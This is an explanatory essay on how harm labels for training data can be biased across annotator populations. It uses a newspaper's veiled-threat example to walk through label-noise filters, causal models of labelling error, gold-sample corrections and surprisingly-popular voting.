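| Population | "Harmful" labels, all deleted | "Harmless" labels, all kept | Share of labels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| B | 80 | 20 | 80% |

All 830 remaining labels are "harmless". The annotators now agree perfectly, and the model's measured accuracy rises from 83% to 100%. Reversing the suspect labels, as Nahum and colleagues also did, would be worse, because 80 labels from B would then be the opposite of what the company's annotators meant.

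The company could start by comparing the share of each population's labels that the filter deletes, broken down by label ("harmful" or "harmless") and by kind of comment. A high rate for B might only mean that B's annotators are careless. But if the filter deletes 3% of B's labels on ordinary insults and 80% on veiled threats, carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

The company could then ask other people from B to judge a random sample of deleted and kept labels without knowing which are which. If they agree with most of the deleted labels, the filter is removing a view that people in B share. To find out whether that view is correct, the company needs evidence of harm. It could take comments that preceded documented attacks, label them harmful, add them to the training data and count how many the filter removes. This only works for harms the company already knows about.

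Filtering also shrinks the training set, so its effect on the finished model needs a separate test. Nahum and colleagues controlled for this by removing or reversing the same number of labels at random. The company could train one model on all the labels, one on the filtered labels and one after a random deletion of the same size, then test all three on veiled threats labelled by B. If the filtered model misses more threats than the one with random deletions, the filter is doing harm. The company could still use its list of suspect labels to choose which comments to show to more annotators, as long as some of those annotators come from B.

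## Causal models of labelling error and evidence from outside the labels

If the newspaper company knew why annotators from population A overlook veiled family threats, it could correct the labels for those comments without distorting the rest. A causal graph can help it find out. The graph shows what influences a label, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects.

### The causal graph of a harm label

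For the remark about the brothers, the graph contains the comment's content, its true harm (whether it puts the woman in danger), the annotator's culture, the instructions, the label, and the ways the company selected its comments and annotators:

| Arrow | Example | Does it bias the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Content → true harm | The remark encourages the brothers to attack | No, this is what the label should reflect |
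| Content → label | The annotator reads the remark | Only if the annotator reacts to something unrelated to harm, such as dialect |
| Annotator's culture → label | An annotator from B has heard of such attacks | Yes if the target is harm itself, no if it is the view of the annotator's own community |
| Instructions → label | One version asks about rudeness, another about danger | Yes, if the company wants both versions to measure the same thing |
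| Selection of comments → dataset | A keyword search misses threats without hostile words | It changes no label but can leave out a whole kind of harm |
| Selection of annotators → annotator's culture | A platform recruits mostly in A | It determines whose errors dominate |

Annotators see the comment but not what later happens to the woman, so the causal graph has no arrow from true harm to the label. The harm and the label are correlated only because the comment's content affects both. An annotator who doesn't know what such remarks can lead to will miss the harm, however carefully they read.

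The effect of culture also depends on the content. Chew and colleagues split label error into item, annotator and momentary parts. When they assume a single truth for everyone, this split cannot represent a comment that misleads A but not B. The company would have to add a part that depends on both the item and the annotator's population.

### Interventions that measure an arrow

Researchers measure an arrow in a causal diagram by changing one cause and holding the others fixed. The company could change the annotator by showing the same comments to people from A and B. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) defines annotation bias through a similar comparison, between annotators with a certain attribute and those without it. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct label, but it gives a bias of zero when both groups overlook the same harm. Because researchers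 can't assign people to cultures at random, part of any difference may also come from age or education.

Instructions and layouts are easier to study because researchers can assign them at random. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) assigned each of 917 American annotators to one of five layouts for labelling tweets from the same set of 3,000. All the annotators first read the same definitions. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen, 26.8% of the labels were "hate speech". The figure was 33.5% when annotators labelled all their tweets for hate speech before labelling any for offensive language.

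The layout also affected models trained on the labels. For offensive language, the predictions of the four models trained on labels from multi-screen layouts agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 to 0.90). The model trained on labels from the single-screen layout agreed less with them (0.68 to 0.75).

Language models can be even more sensitive to the design of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under 12 designs. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Repeating a design with the same model changed little (median kappa 0.91), so a developer who tested only one design would have found the labels reliable. Across designs, median kappa fell to 0.76. Showing tweets in batches of six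 raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

Changing the design shifted the models' estimates about twice as much as changing the layout had shifted the human estimates. This comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because their designs also differed in batching and in whether the prompt asked for a confidence score.

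Finally, the company can change one feature of the comment. Suppose it replaces "brothers" with "lawyer" and gets these results:

| Comment | A calls it harmful | B calls it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| "Her brothers will know what to do" | 10% | 80% |
| "Her lawyer will know what to do" | 8% | 12% |
| Effect of the word | 2 points | 68 points |

B's annotators are reacting to the brothers and not to the rest of the sentence. If they were strict in general, both of B's figures would have been higher.

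This kind of test would also help to interpret a result in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In one of its studies, conservative annotators and those with more traditional values rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Some of these posts may also have been vulgar, so the annotators could have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Rewriting the posts in another dialect while keeping the swear words would separate the two explanations.

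An intervention of this kind shows what annotators respond to, but not whether they should respond to it. That depends on the causal effect of the content on true harm, which the labels can't measure.

### Causal models of item-dependent error

The company can't run an experiment for every kind of comment. Some methods instead combine ordinary labels with an assumed causal graph to estimate item-dependent error, whose rate varies with what the item is about. The class-conditional corrections described earlier would miss this variation.

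Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, assume that the true label causes the item. They give the example of a photograph of a house number, where the number existed first and the photograph followed. Their graph implies that

P(*X*, *Ỹ*, *Y*, *Z*) = P(*Y*) × P(*Z*) × P(*X* | *Y*, *Z*) × P(*Ỹ* | *X*, *Y*)

where *X* is the photograph, *Y* is the true number, *Z* covers other influences such as lighting and font, and *Ỹ* is the annotator's label. If this is right, photographs of the same number should resemble one another, so the photographs themselves give clues about which labels are wrong.

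The method, CausalNL, uses four neural networks. The first estimates the true label from the item. The second summarises everything else about the item in a short list of numbers. The third reconstructs the item from the estimated label and the summary, and the fourth predicts the annotator's label from the item and the estimated label. Because the summary is too short to describe the item fully, the third network also needs useful information from the estimated label. This sorts the items into groups but doesn't establish which label each group corresponds to. CausalNL matches groups to labels by training two copies of the system, each on labels that the other selects because they appear reliable.

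Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, divide each item into a part *X₁* that determines the true label and a part *X₂* that can mislead annotators. They prove that, under their graph,

P(*Ỹ* | do(*Y*), *X*) = P(*Ỹ* | *Y*, *X₂*)

Here do(*Y*) means setting the true label by intervention. The method can use the equation to work out the error rates if it can recover *X₂*. The true label is still unknown, so Li and colleagues treat labels as true when they fit the model well.

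Both papers report accuracy on images with correct labels:

| Training data | Ordinary training | CausalNL | Causal transition matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, about half of the labels wrong | 51.0% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), about half wrong | 39.4% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), about half wrong | 14.4% | 32.1% | 34.4% |
| Clothing1M (clothes, real labelling errors) | 68.88% | 72.24% | 72.25% |

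The gains are large when half the labels are wrong, but with 20% wrong, CausalNL beat the best alternative on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 points. On Clothing1M, the only dataset in the table with real errors, both methods improved on ordinary training by about 3.4 points. Yao and colleagues reported 72.24% for CausalNL on Clothing1M, but Li and colleagues list it at 68.90%. The lower figure makes Li and colleagues' own method look much better by comparison.

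Neither paper tested its method on text, on harm labels, or on labels from different cultures. Yao and colleagues also did not prove that their graph identifies the error rates, leaving that to future work.

The assumptions fit comments less well than photographs. If harm means that the writer intends to threaten, the intention causes the text, as the house number causes the photograph. If harm means that someone gets hurt, the text comes before the harm, and looking at many comments may not show which ones lead to attacks. The remark about the brothers also resembles kind remarks about families, so a method that groups similar comments could group it with those.

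Treating well-fitting labels as true is an even bigger problem, for the same reason that filters for suspect labels delete B's correct ones. With ten kinds of object, the right label can still be the most common when half the labels are wrong, but with only two labels, it can't be the most common for a type of comment that most annotators get wrong.

### Labels as proxies for harm

Guerdan and colleagues draw a more general graph for models that support decisions. It contains an unobserved target, the proxy that a dataset records in its place, the information available to the model, information it lacks, and earlier decisions. They identify five ways in which a proxy can mislead:

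| Problem | Example for the company |
|---|---|
| Measurement error: the proxy differs systematically from the target | A's annotators call a threat harmless |
| Intervention effects: a decision changes the outcome | A moderator warns the woman, and nobody attacks her |
| Selective labels: the outcome is visible only after some decisions | Nobody can see what a removed comment would have led to |
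| Selection bias: earlier decisions depended on the case | The comments left up are those the old filter considered mild |
| Confounding: something unrecorded affected both decision and outcome | A worried friend asked a moderator to delete the comment and also hid the woman |

Of the five problems, only measurement error affects annotation, because a moderator's decision doesn't change what an annotator thinks of the text. The other four appear if the company replaces its labels with outcomes such as attacks.

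Guerdan and colleagues separate the measurement model, which links the proxy to the target, from the prediction model, which learns to predict the proxy. Accuracy on held-out labels tests only the prediction model. They recommend looking for faults in the measurement model with a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which researchers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. For example, a model that predicted A's labels perfectly would still leave the remark about the brothers online.

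They also suggest checking a model against other proxies. The company could see whether the model's scores predict readers' reports and police records as well as labels. But readers from A would probably not report the threats that A's annotators overlook, so agreement with their reports would prove little.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few gold ones

If the company can get trustworthy labels for a small sample, it can correct its estimates without a causal model of A's errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. It requires the company to choose the sample itself and to know each comment's probability *π* of being chosen, which can't be zero. The corrected value of a comment is

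prediction + (*R* / *π*) × (gold label − prediction)

where *R* is 1 if the comment has a gold label and 0 if not. The prediction normally comes from a model trained on the gold labels, but it can simply be the ordinary label.

Suppose A's annotators label 10,000 comments and flag 1,600 of them, or 16%. The company picks 500 at random for gold labels, so *π* is 0.05 and each correction counts 20 times:

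| A's label | Gold label | Comments in the sample | Corrected value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 60 | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmless | 20 | 1 − 20 = −19 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 40 | 0 + 20 = 20 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 380 | 0 |

The 40 missed harms add 800 to A's total of 1,600, and the 20 false alarms subtract 400. The corrected total is 2,000, or 20% of the comments. This correction does not depend on A missing every kind of harm at the same rate.

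Using both sets of labels is also somewhat more precise than using the gold labels alone:

| Labels used | Estimated share of harmful comments | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's 10,000 labels | 16% | 0.7 points |
| 500 gold labels | 20% | 3.5 points |
| Both, with A's label as the prediction | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Both, with a prediction fitted to the gold labels | 20% | 2.8 points |

A's labels give the most precise estimate, but it is wrong. In the last row, the cheap labels help about as much as 260 extra gold labels would.

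Egami and colleagues found a smaller benefit when the cheap labels were poor. They estimated the share of toxic texts in a set of 500 using labels from a language model that was right 56.6% of the time. The uncorrected estimate was off by 34.8 percentage points on average. The correction removed this bias using 100 gold labels, but its typical error was 4.9 points, only slightly below the 5.0 from the gold labels alone. For misinformation, where the model was right 77.6% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with gold labels alone to 4.3.

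The method estimates shares and relationships, such as how often a filter misses threats, but it can't be used to decide whether to remove a particular comment, because a value of 20 or −19 has no meaning for a single comment.

A random sample may also contain very few examples of a rare harm. If 100 of the 10,000 comments are veiled family threats, a sample of 500 will include about five. Suppose the company suspects comments that mention relatives, of which there are 400, including all the threats. It could randomly choose 200 of these and 300 of the other 9,600. The sample would then contain about 50 threats, and the company could keep the overall estimate unbiased by weighting each comment according to its known probability of selection.

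Gold labels contain mistakes too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) extend the method to a common arrangement in which two annotators label the sample and an adjudicator decides some of the cases. They tested it on Wikipedia comments by estimating how strongly personal attacks were related to whether the writer was logged in. When they used the two annotators' majority label as gold, the estimate differed from the reference value of −1.42 by 0.33, and its 95% confidence interval never contained that value. With an adjudicated label for about a quarter of the sample, the error averaged 0.009. The reference value came from other crowd workers, so the test can't show how the method handles harms that crowd workers in general overlook.

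The method requires an expert adjudicator to see some comments on which the annotators agree. To save money, many companies would send the expert only the comments on which they disagree. If both annotators come from A, the expert would then not see most veiled threats, which only the expert might recognise.

*Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) uses a different feature of the causal graph. If annotators see only the text, facts such as the writer's political party can affect the label only through the text. Using this restriction reduced the standard error by about a third in a study of how American politicians spoke about immigrants.

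When each text has several labels, the method can also correct annotators' mistakes, but only if the mistakes don't depend on the true label or on the content. Mistakes caused by a blind spot depend on both, so the method can't be relied on to correct them. Nakamura also assumes that each text has one correct label, which fails if the remark about the brothers is a threat under one news story and kind under another. To satisfy that assumption, the company would have to include the news story in the text.

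### Where gold labels for harm could come from

All gold-sample corrections move the estimate towards the gold labels, so they reproduce any errors in those labels. If the gold annotators miss a quarter of the harmful comments and raise no false alarms, the company's corrected estimate will be about 15% instead of 20%, and the company won't be able to detect the mistake from the calculation.

One source of evidence is the people a comment could hurt. *ModelCitizens* (2025) contains 40,000 toxicity labels from 828 American annotators, half from members of the group a post targets and half from outsiders. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) similarly compares pools of African American and LGBTQ annotators. The company could ask women who have left their marriages how they read remarks about brothers.

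These labels over-represent people who are able and willing to answer. *ModelCitizens* covers eight of the 13 groups in its source material, partly because those eight were well represented on the recruitment platform Prolific. A woman under threat may be afraid to report it, and another may be so used to threats that she no longer counts them as harm. Reports can also be strategic, for example when a political group reports its critics. People who share the target's identity may also not have experienced the danger themselves.

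Measured outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, but they require a definition of what counts as a harmful outcome. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off someone is with how well off they would have been under a default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate. The first harms no one, but the second kills some patients who would have lived without it. These patients make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total, so the second treatment's expected harm is 0.1.

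Suppose relatives attack 20 of every 1,000 women about whom such a remark stays online, and would attack 15 of every 1,000 if the company removed it. The remark then causes at least five attacks per 1,000 women. It could cause up to 20 if it also warned the 15 women who would otherwise have been attacked, and they escaped. Even a perfect experiment couldn't determine the actual number, because nobody can observe the same woman both with and without the remark. Richens and colleagues therefore need a causal model of how the remark leads to attacks, although they can calculate an upper limit without one.

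The choice of default also matters, because leaving the remark online may look harmless compared with doing nothing but harmful compared with removing it and warning the woman. The measure of well-being matters too, since it would miss humiliation if it counted only injuries.

Outcome records also have gaps. Where police treat violence by brothers as a private matter, they may record few attacks, and the remark will look safe in the places where it is most dangerous. Serious outcomes are rare, so the company might have to wait years for enough cases.

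Specialists, such as shelter workers or researchers who study family violence, can recognise warning signs before anyone is hurt. But they see an unusually large share of severe cases, which could lead them to overestimate the danger of an ordinary remark. Specialists trained in the same tradition can also all miss what that tradition overlooks. The company could test specialists on old comments whose consequences it knows, without telling them what happened.

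Deliberation brings annotators from A and B together to exchange reasons, which is the kind of test a constructivist would want. An annotator from A who has never heard of attacks by brothers can learn about them from the conversation. But confident or high-status people can dominate, and a woman from B may stay silent in front of men from her own community. Recording private labels before and after the discussion, along with the reason for each change, would help the company distinguish learning from social pressure.

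### Errors that every population shares

If every source of gold labels overlooks the same harm, none of these corrections will find it. The earlier calculation with hidden harms showed that extra labels from people with the same blind spot don't help either. A correction is more likely to find the harm if a few people recognise it but the others outvote them.

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces a method that can find the correct answer even when most people are wrong. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted.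 "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method chooses it even if most people say yes.

Suppose a fifth of annotators, spread across all populations, know about attacks by brothers:

| Annotators | Share | Own label | Predicted share of "harmful" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 20% | Harmful | 20% |
| Uninformed | 80% | Harmless | 5% |

The average prediction is that 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% will say "harmful". In fact 20% do, so the method chooses "harmful", although a majority vote would choose "harmless".

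Let *a* be the informed share and *u* the uninformed annotators' prediction. If the informed predict their own share correctly, the method chooses "harmful" when

*a* > *a* × *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

which simplifies to *a* > *u*. The informed minority has to be larger than the others expect. If only 2% of annotators know about such attacks and the rest predict 5%, the method fails. It also fails if nobody knows.

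Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesion diagnoses and artwork prices, and it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. All these questions have answers that someone can check. Their theory assumes that people disagree because they have different evidence about the same facts.

The method can favour prejudice when annotators differ in their values. Suppose 20% of annotators call a gay couple's wedding announcement harmful and know that they are a minority, while the others predict that only 5% will call it harmful. These numbers are the same as in the table, so the method labels the announcement harmful. The company should therefore restrict the method to factual questions, such as "Is this woman in danger?"

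The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our whole society, including its specialists, is probably overlooking a serious harm. One of his arguments is inductive. Most past societies took part in great wrongs, such as slavery, without recognising them as wrong, so ours probably does too.

His other argument is that a society can go wrong in many different ways. It may be mistaken about who matters morally, what is bad for them or what we owe them. Even if each possible mistake is unlikely, it is much less likely that we have avoided them all. With 20 independent possibilities at 5% each, the probability of at least one serious mistake is

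1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The result depends heavily on the numbers. At 1% each, it falls to 18%. The possibilities also may not be independent. A society that reasons well about one question may reason well about others, which would make it more likely that we have avoided every mistake.

Critics of the inductive argument can reply that modern societies have learned from the past and let more people object to how others treat them. That is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, though many earlier societies also thought themselves more enlightened than their ancestors. A relativist can object that slavery was acceptable by the standards of some societies that practised it, in which case the argument applies only to societies that violate standards they already accept. Critics might also say that if our moral judgement is so unreliable, we can't trust our condemnation of the past. But wrongly condemning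 slavery would itself be a serious moral error, so this objection doesn't show that we avoid such errors.

Even if Williams is right, we can't tell from his arguments which of today's "harmless" labels are wrong. A company that responded by flagging more comments of every kind would mostly suppress harmless ones. Williams recommends treating research into our moral mistakes as urgent, and keeping the resources and flexibility to change course quickly once we discover one. For the newspaper company, that would mean keeping the original comments and every individual label, and setting aside money to relabel old data when someone identifies a harm that the company's categories left out.
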